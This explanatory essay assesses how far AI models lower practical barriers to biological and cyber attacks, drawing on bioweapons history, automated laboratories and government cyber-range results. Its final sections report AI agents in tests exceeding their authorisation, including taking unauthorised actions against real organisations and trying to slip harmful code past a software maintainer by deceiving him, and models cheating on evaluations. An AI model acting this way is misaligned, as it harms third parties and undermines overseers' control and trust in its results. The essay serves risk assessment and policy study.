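Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains such delays partly by what she calls communal knowledge, which corresponds to a team's collective tacit knowledge. When a team splits up, its members keep their individual knowledge, but what they knew together tends to disappear. A visiting delegation can therefore restore only part of the original institute's knowledge.

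Other problems may account for some of the five years. The roundtable on her book describes a Soviet programme hampered by rigid planning, shortages, political interference and falsified results, any of which could delay a transfer. The case still shows that complete-looking documents, samples and a cooperative sender weren't enough to make the work quick, and that time and personal contact overcame the obstacle.

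Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book compares five biological weapons programmes:

| Programme | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Several working weapons, but its later and more ambitious research stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective weapons |
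| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | 6 years | About $10 million | No working weapon |

The Soviet Union spent about 50 times as much as the United States, but its results were not proportionally better. Money still mattered to some degree, since the two programmes that produced working weapons were also by far the largest. The smaller programmes lacked both funds and good organisation, so we can't tell from their failures which mattered more.

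### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo ran the best-documented weapons programmes of any non-state group. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) investigated them in *Aum Shinrikyo* with the help of former insiders. The group had money, scientists who believed in its cause and years to work in relative peace. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers its organisation and resources closer to those of a state than to those of most terrorist groups.

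These advantages did not produce reliable results. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said at the launch of the study's first edition that laboratory work of this kind requires "a hands-on feel". CNAS, the think tank that published the study, quotes him in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Management also contributed to the unreliable results. According to reviewers of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, covert programmes such as Aum's chose people for loyalty over expertise. Aum also lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area to avoid attention.

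Yet in 1995 Aum released a nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and making many more seriously ill. In Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011), the defence analyst Steven Bucci draws the opposite lesson from Danzig's study, arguing that a small group did what many experts thought only states could do, and that only luck and the cult's strange internal dynamics prevented a much worse outcome. CNAS (2011) quotes a columnist who compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

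Both readings fit the facts because they concern different questions. An army needs a weapon that works nearly every time, whereas a group that wants to cause terror may need only one success. If each of an organisation's projects has a one-in-five chance of success, independent of the others, it has about a two-in-three chance of completing at least one project in five attempts. A record of mostly failures is therefore poor reassurance when a single success does great damage.

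### How much the failures prove

Iraq, South Africa and Aum are only three cases. If every small covert programme had a one-in-three chance of producing a working biological weapon, all three would still fail about 30% of the time. The record is good evidence that success isn't easy, but it can't show that it is very unlikely.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because historians learn about a programme when inspectors uncover it, participants talk or an attack leads to arrests. The record would miss a programme that succeeded, stayed hidden and never used its weapon. It would also miss a group that gave up after a few months, which may well be more common. The known cases could therefore make success look either rarer or more common than it is, though an undetected success would matter far more than an undetected failure.

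Scholars also disagree about what counts as failure. In the roundtable, the political scientist Jacques Hymans objected that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never clearly defined success. He argued that a 1979 accident at a Soviet facility might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been different. He also noted that the South African programme achieved its main aim, since death squads used its assassination weapons extensively.

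Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that her standard for success was a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and that the accident involved an unfinished product. By this standard the Soviet Union and the United States succeeded and the other three did not. The standard is reasonable for comparing weapons programmes, but Hymans's objection still holds for estimating danger to the public, because a programme can fall short of its military goals and still be able to kill many people.

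Secrecy further complicates the explanation. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), an article that preceded the book, argues that knowledge spreads less easily in covert programmes because members can't freely consult outsiders or even colleagues, and leaders divide up the work to prevent leaks. In her more recent essay, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the threat of an inspection or police activity has led programmes to stop work, move equipment and possibly destroy documents.

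Why these programmes failed matters for predicting the effect of better information. A source that supplied know-how might have changed the outcome if members lacked it, but would have changed little if the programmes failed because of fear, faked results and constant disruption. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that such causes reinforce one another and that none explains the outcomes alone.

Her exchange with Hymans about the Soviet successes illustrates how hard it is to separate them. He asked how such a badly run programme accomplished anything, and suggested that its size and fragmentation might have sheltered scientists from Moscow. She answered that the secret police and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility. She credited the successes to a few directors and politicians who worked around the system, and said that fragmentation kept their achievements from spreading.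 She added that South Africa's scientists were completely free from political and military control, and that their director used this freedom for personal gain.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't regard the barriers as permanent either. When another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, asked whether governments should let hostile groups waste their resources on biological weapons, she rejected the idea, partly because what is unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another.

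### Which roles a model could fill

The roundtable identifies several organisational roles that successful projects depend on. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American wartime bomb project, connected the scientists with political leaders, told those leaders what was feasible and defended the budget. The American biological weapons programme had no such person, and its projects stopped and started as support came and went. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, made the parts of the project work together. Other people moved around the organisation and learned who knew what.

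None of the participants discussed whether an AI could do these jobs, and the arguments published since then have mostly been about advice. On the de-skilling view, new technology reduces the need for expertise. If models can explain the parts of tacit knowledge, as RAND's 2025 paper suggests, they could take over whatever part of a role people can put into words. They could most plausibly take over knowing who knows what, because it is largely information.

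Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a team's knowledge arises from working together, and that no individual can hold all of it. An adviser who helps each member separately doesn't necessarily help them coordinate. She also emphasises integration, the work of fitting together stages that require different skills and depend on one another's results. Groves's role seems furthest from what either argument covers, since it rested on authority and the trust of political leaders.

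Neither side has tested its claims on an organisation, and the historical programmes ended before capable language models existed.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that since the 1980s people have expected each new biological technology to make expertise unnecessary, and she argues that access to technology was never the main obstacle. But her strongest historical case, the Soviet programme, is a weak test of such predictions. Montgomery pointed out that the programme had so many problems that its failure to exploit newer methods is little evidence of whether those methods work. A better-run organisation might have got more out of them.

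Dennis gives examples of de-skilling that did happen, though slowly. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often couldn't build one without hiring a student of its inventor. Companies now sell accelerators to industry. A standard technique for copying DNA at first depended on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, until manufacturers built much of that skill into a machine. Users still need training to run the machine, but they don't have to learn the original craft.

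## Materials, equipment and machines that do the work

The machine for copying DNA made technicians with exceptional manual skill unnecessary, but a laboratory still has to buy it, house it and keep it supplied. People can't acquire materials, instruments, premises or permission by reading or practising. Participants in the Active Site trial worked in a stocked laboratory, and the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment only had to produce a design, so neither study measured how hard these things are to obtain.

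### Materials, premises and permission

Other people help decide whether someone can do dangerous work, regardless of what that person knows. Suppliers check their customers, authorities license people and buildings, and inspectors visit.

In the engine example, the chance of getting replacement parts was 0.9. Suppose the parts become controlled goods, and that chance falls to 0.1 for both the beginner and the mechanic. Good advice still multiplies each restorer's overall chance of success by 3.6. But the mechanic's gain from the advice shrinks from 48 percentage points to about 5, and the beginner's from 3.5 points to about 0.4. A control on materials therefore limits the effect of better advice without restricting the advice. It also applies to people who already have the manual skill.

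The same controls can also prevent accidents. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes that tracking dangerous materials and controlling access to them are mainly meant to prevent diversion and deliberate release. These measures also help ensure that only trained people handle the materials. GovAI expects AI to increase both the amount of advanced biological work and the number of people attempting it, so accidents could become more common.

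### AutoDNA

Hand skill, unlike materials and permission, might come from a machine. One recent attempt is AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan experiments with DNA and operate the instruments that carry them out. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) described an early version in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and *Nature* published the results of a later one in November 2026.

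A user types a request in ordinary language. A planning agent designs the experiment with help from other agents, which search the scientific literature, check what is in stock and suggest explanations when results are disappointing. A coding agent turns the plan into code for the instruments. Another agent schedules and runs the code, then reports the results to the planner, which decides whether to try again.

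| | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| Agents | Choosing and revising procedures, writing and correcting code, dividing the instruments among experiments |
| Instruments | Measuring and moving liquids, moving tubes, heating, spinning, taking readings |
| People | Building and configuring the laboratory, preparing and restocking supplies, clearing waste, fixing some equipment faults, interpreting some results |

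In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored a short text in DNA and read it back correctly. The published run took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, according to the Chinese technology news service 网易科技 (*刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature*, 2026). During the run, people mainly cleared waste and restocked supplies when the system prompted them.

That is about one operation every 64 seconds for eight and a half days. If every operation had to succeed and nothing could be corrected, even a 50% chance of finishing would require a success rate of 99.994% per operation. The real requirement was probably lower, because some errors do no harm and the stored message included a way to correct others. Still, few people could work so consistently for so long, which gives machines an advantage in any long chain of steps.

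In the early version, the agents also had to find a better way of building DNA strands one letter at a time. Over several rounds of experiments, they raised the average success rate per letter from 93.0% to about 98%. By the chain formula, this raises the share of complete eight-letter strands from 56% to about 85%. Wu and colleagues describe the final result as comparable to one that human experts had published. When the agents then tried to shorten the procedure, quality fell and they stopped.

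Some of the agents' contributions were weak tacit knowledge. In a diagnostic test, the user didn't mention closing the tubes before warming them, but the coding agent added the step. It also detected that its code had left out a transfer of liquid, which would have left the instruments processing empty containers. The readings from the finished test were statistically equivalent to those from the same test done by hand.

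People were still needed at both ends of the process. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that human expertise supports AutoDNA even when the person requesting an experiment has none. He also notes that the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals, and that the *Nature* paper doesn't measure how much the system would help a novice.

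Interpreting results can be as hard as producing them. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose developers reported in a 2023 paper that its robots had made dozens of new materials within days. They later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims.

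### OpenAI's experiments on harmless tasks

OpenAI has tested models in the laboratory with both people and robots doing the physical work. In *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine procedure for copying pieces of DNA in harmless bacteria. Scientists carried out the proposals and uploaded the results, which the model used to make its next proposals. From the same amount of DNA, the best version produced 79 times as many verified copies as the standard procedure.

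Three independent repeats support that figure. The first round of measurements was less reliable because the scientists tested each proposal only once. When they retested the eight best, many had smaller effects. Most of the final gain came from a simple change in handling that scientists generally avoid. A model can therefore sometimes improve on the habits of skilled people, if skilled people test its ideas.

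OpenAI's partners also built a robot that could follow written instructions for this kind of procedure. They compared its work with that of scientists, using the standard procedure and an improved one from an early round. The improved procedure was 2.39 times as productive as the standard one when scientists carried it out, and 2.13 times when the robot did.

But the robot's absolute yields were only about a tenth of the scientists'. The ratios don't show this shortfall because it affected both of the robot's procedures, as with the beginner and the mechanic in the engine example. The robot was good enough to identify the better procedure, which is what an experiment of this kind requires. Someone who needed the product itself would have got much less of it from the robot. OpenAI lists precision and the finer points of handling cells by hand among the things to improve.

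OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a second project, in which robots did much more of the work. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to a software-controlled automated laboratory. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a harmless protein and cut the production cost by 40% from the best earlier result. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had achieved that earlier result, called the achievement "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

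The robots' main advantage here was that they could make many more attempts. OpenAI estimates that an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might take to run dozens. This leaves room for many failures and helps a model separate real effects from random variation, which is considerable in biology.

The project also illustrates domain distance. Results in the small wells that robots use often differ from results in test tubes, because conditions such as mixing change with container size and shape. The best recipe for a robot may therefore not be the best for a person at a bench. OpenAI demonstrated the improvement for only one protein and one production system.

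A machine may also be unable to follow a written plan. Before each round, a program checked that the robots could physically carry out GPT-5's designs. This prevented what OpenAI calls "paper experiments", which look plausible only as text. People still supervised improvements to the procedure and the handling of ingredients, which OpenAI says involve practical details that need experienced operators.

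Design is advancing faster than testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who wrote a commentary on AutoDNA for *Nature*, observed that AI may design a promising molecule in minutes, but testing it takes weeks or months and a lot of labour.

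### Simulated laboratories

A simulation gives an answer sooner than laboratory work, which makes it attractive to a developer deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out in simulation. According to the description quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model had to modify three harmless organisms and check the results, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data without further guidance once the run started.

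The simulation covers far more of a project than a set of written questions does. But the model "handles" a sample by issuing a command, and the software determines what happens. The test can therefore measure whether the model chooses the right action, keeps track of its materials and responds sensibly to a failure, but not how well a person or a robot would perform the action. It also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which leaves out the problem of access. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a concerning result.

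Simulations are good at finding errors in the plan itself. AutoDNA runs its code in a simulated laboratory before using the real instruments. Zou describes a case in which this revealed that the code would take a reading before the sample was in the instrument. The error was visible in the instructions, so the simulation didn't need to reproduce any biology to find it.

Real experiments also go wrong in ways that the instructions don't mention. The August 2026 preprint *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* calls this the "reality gap" and gives examples such as failures that produce no warning, gradual drift, contamination and mixed-up samples. A simulation includes such problems only if its designers thought of them and knew how often they occur.

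Even rare problems matter in a long project. In an invented example, a project has 30 steps, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time in simulation. It would finish about 74% of its simulated projects. If each real step also has a 3% chance of failing for a reason that the simulation omits, it would finish about 30% of real ones. A simulation could also underestimate success by leaving out a clue, such as a liquid turning cloudy, that would have alerted a person to a mistake in time to correct it.

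### Where the physical skill comes from

Neither AutoDNA nor OpenAI's robot is evidence that a model acquires physical skill by learning from text, although both turn written instructions into movement. Wu and colleagues had their coding agent program the same experiment with and without a description of what the instruments could do. The agent wrote working code only when it had the description. Otherwise it wrote a general outline, with no commands that a particular machine could carry out.

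The description reduces each instrument to a few named functions. A pipette, for example, can transfer liquid or mix it. The agents can write these descriptions from the instruments' manuals, so general language skill is enough for much of the work. But the language model only decides when to transfer the liquid. Engineers built the hardware to position the pipette to within thousandths of a millimetre.

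OpenAI's robot divides the work similarly. A language model translates plain English into actions, a vision system finds the equipment, and a separate planner plans safe and accurate movements. The robot followed the right procedure but got only a tenth of the yield, which is the most direct evidence here that understanding an instruction is different from carrying it out well.

Handling unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar room would be a stricter test of general physical skill. A technician who changes jobs has to find the equipment, get used to a different pipette and work at a crowded bench. AutoDNA works in a laboratory that people built around it, and developers tuned OpenAI's robot for variants of one procedure. That robot fell well short of the scientists even on that procedure, so its success there is weak evidence of what it could do elsewhere.

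Language models are more promising for programming robots than for controlling their movements. *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), from the US national laboratory PNNL, reports that setting up an experiment on an automated robot is surprisingly slow. PNNL researchers built an AI system that translates a scientist's goals into the robot's language. The system reduces the need for programming skill, but scientists still need the robot.

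Moving an automated procedure to another laboratory is also difficult. Zou notes that manufacturers use different programming interfaces, and he fears that without a common standard every automated laboratory will be a custom engineering project. The Soviet institute had a similar problem when it sent complete instructions to a facility with different conditions. A common standard would solve part of the problem for machines, but laboratories would still differ in their supplies, maintenance and buildings.

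### Who controls the machine

One reading of these results is that automation turns manual skill into software. A technician may need years to train a successor, but a laboratory can copy a program in seconds. If the program works on another machine, the second laboratory can use the skill without anyone there learning it. AutoDNA supports this reading for the person making the request, who doesn't have to do any pipetting.

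The other reading is that automation moves the barrier to whoever owns and supervises the machine. Someone still has to pay for it, keep it working and decide which experiments it will run. In the engine example, suppose a machine does both of the beginner's manual jobs as well as the mechanic would. With good advice, the beginner's chance of success then rises from 4.9% to 66%, but only if the owner lets the beginner use the machine. If the chance of getting permission is below about 7%, the beginner is more likely to succeed by hand than by relying on the machine.

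So far the evidence mostly supports the second reading. AutoDNA and the Ginkgo laboratory both depend on experienced staff, who are in a position to notice what the machines are doing. But this safeguard works only if someone is paying attention. Turner quotes Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, who worries that people will set up an operation like AutoDNA and then be unable to keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that such a laboratory would need a dedicated safety and security plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

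The checks that make automated experiments run properly don't provide this supervision. For example, a simulation can confirm that a sample is in the right place without assessing whether the experiment should happen. Zou therefore recommends screening proposed experiments before a laboratory carries them out, and GovAI proposes standards for physical containment and rules on when to halt an automated experiment for review. Turner wants evaluators to test the complete system, including whether its screening correctly identifies prohibited work, because testing only the language model's answers wouldn't show whether the screening works.

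The balance could change if such machines became as common as DNA-copying machines. They would have many more owners, and each owner might employ fewer experts. It is therefore worth measuring how many skilled people an automated laboratory needs to keep running, as well as what its agents can do. If that number fell sharply, the execution barrier would be getting lower even if the models' scores on written tests stayed the same.

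## Cyber attacks: when the actions are themselves text

Engineers had to build a laboratory around AutoDNA's agents before those agents could run an experiment. An agent that attacks a computer network needs no such preparation, because on a computer a correctly written instruction is often the action itself. Its tools are software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

Feedback is also faster. A command usually works or fails within seconds, while someone growing cells may wait days to learn that a batch has died. A failed command rarely uses up anything valuable, so an agent can try many times. By the retry formula, repeated attempts can make up for a low chance of success on each one.

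AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) offers some evidence that feedback matters. AISI let agents work for longer on tests in several fields and measured how much their scores improved. The gains seemed largest in programming, mathematics and computer security, where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. On a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

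Some parts of an attack are still not text. The attacker needs a way into the network, a target worth attacking and enough time to act before somebody notices. If the goal is to steal money, the attacker also has to keep it.

### Cyber skill and programming skill

Developers have reported gains in cyber skill together with gains in ordinary programming. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that internal tests of its upcoming Astra model showed significant advances in both. The company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. The system card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) later confirmed that the model had reached this level, and explains that it can find previously unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". Execution therefore still depends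 on tools and access, although these are easier to obtain than they would be in biology.

The two skills have also improved at similar speeds. AISI tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes a February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, counting tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. That is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Results from METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general.

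We would expect similar rates if the same abilities drove both, but similar rates don't prove this, because developers may also train models specifically on security. AISI's estimate is also uncertain, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models at the time, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of them. Both models were well above the earlier trend.

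If a model's skill at cyber attacks comes mainly from general programming, developers will find it hard to withhold. The filtering experiments in biology removed specialist facts and left other abilities largely intact. But finding mistakes in programs is a routine part of programming, and a model trained to be bad at it would probably program badly in general.

### The 32-step network

Separate tasks don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI therefore uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for testing attacks. Its main range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI first estimated that this would take a human expert 14 hours, and later raised the estimate to 20.

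AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models released over eighteen months. Later results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) and from a joint assessment with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The budget in the table is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model could process during a run.

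| Model | Budget in tokens | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models (July 2026) | 100 million | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

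AISI's May update reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the version tested about a month earlier. A developer can therefore make a model considerably more capable without announcing a new one. In the same update, GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported 2 of 10 when AISI first tested it. With only ten attempts per model, a difference of one run could easily be chance.

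The chain formula helps explain why complete runs appeared so suddenly, because a small improvement at each step can make them common instead of rare. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of about 93% per step to finish one run in ten, and about 99% to finish seven in ten.

But the steps are not equally hard. In the best run of the first study, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps, which would have taken a human expert about 6 of the estimated 14 hours, while the last ten would have taken about eight. Mythos Preview's average also suggests that the later steps are harder. If all steps were equally hard, a model that finishes three runs in ten would complete about 18 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so its failures came later than the formula predicts. That average is about two-thirds of the steps, but it overstates how much of the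 difficult work the model completed.

Kimi K3's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which would let anyone run a copy privately and remove its safeguards. Kimi K3 completed the range a little over three months after AISI reported the first success by any model, though much less reliably. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated that two earlier open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On these figures, a company's safeguards can keep a new cyber ability out of general circulation for only a few months.

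### Buying a longer attack

Claude Opus 4.6 got six steps further with ten times the token budget and no change to the model. In the original study, AISI found that this tenfold increase improved results by up to 59%, and that the person running the agent needed no technical skill to benefit. Progress was roughly log-linear, meaning that multiplying the budget by the same factor added a similar number of steps each time. AISI saw no sign of a plateau at 100 million tokens.

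AISI reports that, until recently, extra budget made little difference because many models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from failures. Newer models are better at long tasks as well as at individual steps, so they gain more from extra time.

The computing required rises roughly in proportion to the time a human expert would need. No model that AISI had tested by the summer of 2026 completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks and might have concluded that the models couldn't carry one out. The token limit also affects AISI's estimates of how long a task the models can complete. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably complete tasks of about two hours, and with 50 million, tasks of about 14 hours.

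A run of 100 million tokens cost only about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get nearly as far. Biology has no equivalent, because cells don't grow faster when a novice asks a model more questions.

It isn't always clear why a model stalls. AISI points out that it may lack the security skill for a particular step or the ability to keep planning over a long run. A missing skill requires a better model or an expert's help, while a larger budget might solve the planning problem.

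### The industrial control range

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment in a factory or power station. It has only seven steps, but models did much worse on it. In the first study, the most recent models completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and no run got past the third.

The low scores on the industrial range are almost no evidence of how well the models handle industrial equipment, because the models never reached the industrial sections. AISI found that Mythos Preview got stuck on the range's ordinary computing sections and warned that its failure didn't necessarily show weakness in industrial settings. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did too. Models have probably read much less about industrial equipment than about office networks, but that gap wouldn't explain why they failed at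 the ordinary steps.

By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. At least in this simulation, general progress also made models better at the industrial part.

A simulated plant is a poor test of physical damage, though, because real plants have staff who can intervene and equipment that varies from site to site. A command to a machine is text, but its physical effect depends on the machine's design and condition. Nevertheless, in *Cyber chief* (2026) from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency's head warns that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. He is well informed, and the range results make his forecast plausible, but they don't establish when such attacks will happen.

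### Zero Energy, a better-defended network

The Last Ones is an easy target in one important respect, because its designers put a route through it that a model will find if it keeps looking. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

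The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review its security. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

How the models worked may matter more than their score. Given only a goal, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Jia and colleagues classed working out an undocumented failure in the laboratory as expert judgement. The models did something similar on a computer network without a person, though they had the advantage of being able to test each idea themselves and see the result at once.

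AISI qualifies the result in several ways. The models' safeguards were off, so members of the public would not have had the same help. AISI had disabled one of the usual protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the setup also gave the models better access than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most organisations' networks today, didn't rely on cloud services. The two successes are strong evidence that models can find their own way through a reasonably secure network, but the range was less secure than the word "hardened" suggests.

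Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risks, reached a more limited conclusion about the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. The two findings are compatible because an attacker may need only one mistake among a network's many programs, settings and accounts, whereas a single well-protected program offers far fewer openings.

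### Defenders and second chances

None of these ranges had human defenders. The Last Ones also had no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an incident. The agents could therefore make as many noisy mistakes as their budgets allowed.

Defenders can take away the advantage of cheap retries. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts on a network, and after each failure the defenders have some chance of noticing and locking it out for good. These invented figures give the chance that the agent eventually succeeds:

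| Chance that defenders notice a failed attempt | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

Defenders may also notice an attack that is going well, which makes long attacks harder on a monitored network. If each of 32 steps has a 5% chance of revealing the agent, even an agent that makes no technical mistakes has only a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed.

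The ranges show little about how well models avoid detection. When Irregular tested this skill, called evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Yet on Zero Energy, where nobody was watching, one of these models always succeeded and the other always failed. If evasion improves more slowly than other skills, progress on undefended ranges will overstate progress against organisations that monitor their networks well.

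Much of this protection disappears if the attacker doesn't care which organisation they breach. An agent that gets one attempt at each of ten networks, with a 30% chance of success each time, will on average get into three. A criminal looking for any victim therefore benefits from such an agent sooner than a spy who needs one particular network.

Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that passes by exploiting a fault in the test may lack the skill the test was meant to measure. But a real attacker would exploit such a fault too, and real networks contain plenty of mistakes.

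### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several security evaluations unintentionally produced evidence about real networks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during these tests, and that most of the models got in by basic means.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

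AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which seven models made 122 attempts at a security challenge with open access to the internet. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a publicly used software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

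These incidents are good evidence that attacking a poorly protected real network can be very similar to attacking a simulated one. The models used the same skills on both, in some cases apparently without recognising the difference. Laboratory simulations can't fail in this way, because a command to a simulated pipette doesn't move a real one unless somebody has connected the two.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about how often an attack on a real organisation would succeed. Testers investigated cases where something went wrong, and there is no comparable count of real systems that models tried and failed to enter. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off safeguards and allowed internet access, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it seem necessary for the agent to go beyond the intended task.

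In AISI's most serious case, the agent was technically able to submit the code but failed because a person had to approve it. AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Flaws found and flaws used

Epoch AI notes that some sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview argued that if models could find security flaws so well, there would be a flood of attacks. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 was released without catastrophe, even though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a reasonable objection to alarm about the immediate effects of a release, but a weaker objection to the test results, because safeguards, defenders or a lack of interested attackers could all keep a real ability from causing harm.

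Finding flaws has become easier. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

A flaw is useful to an attacker only if worthwhile targets use the affected software, they haven't yet installed the fix, and exploiting the flaw works better than the methods the attacker already has. Most flaws probably fail at least one of these conditions, so knowing about a flaw is usually not enough for a useful attack, even though the actions are text.

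The danger can still grow when the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays constant. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 700 of 50,000 recorded flaws and about 1,400 of 100,000. Neither the share nor the count measures the number of attacks, because attackers can use one flaw against a single organisation or against thousands. Attackers have also had less time to exploit flaws recorded late in the year.

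The NCSC's reports changed during the autumn. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on 3 November, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Software makers were also fixing flaws faster than ever, and the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI to exploit old flaws more quickly.

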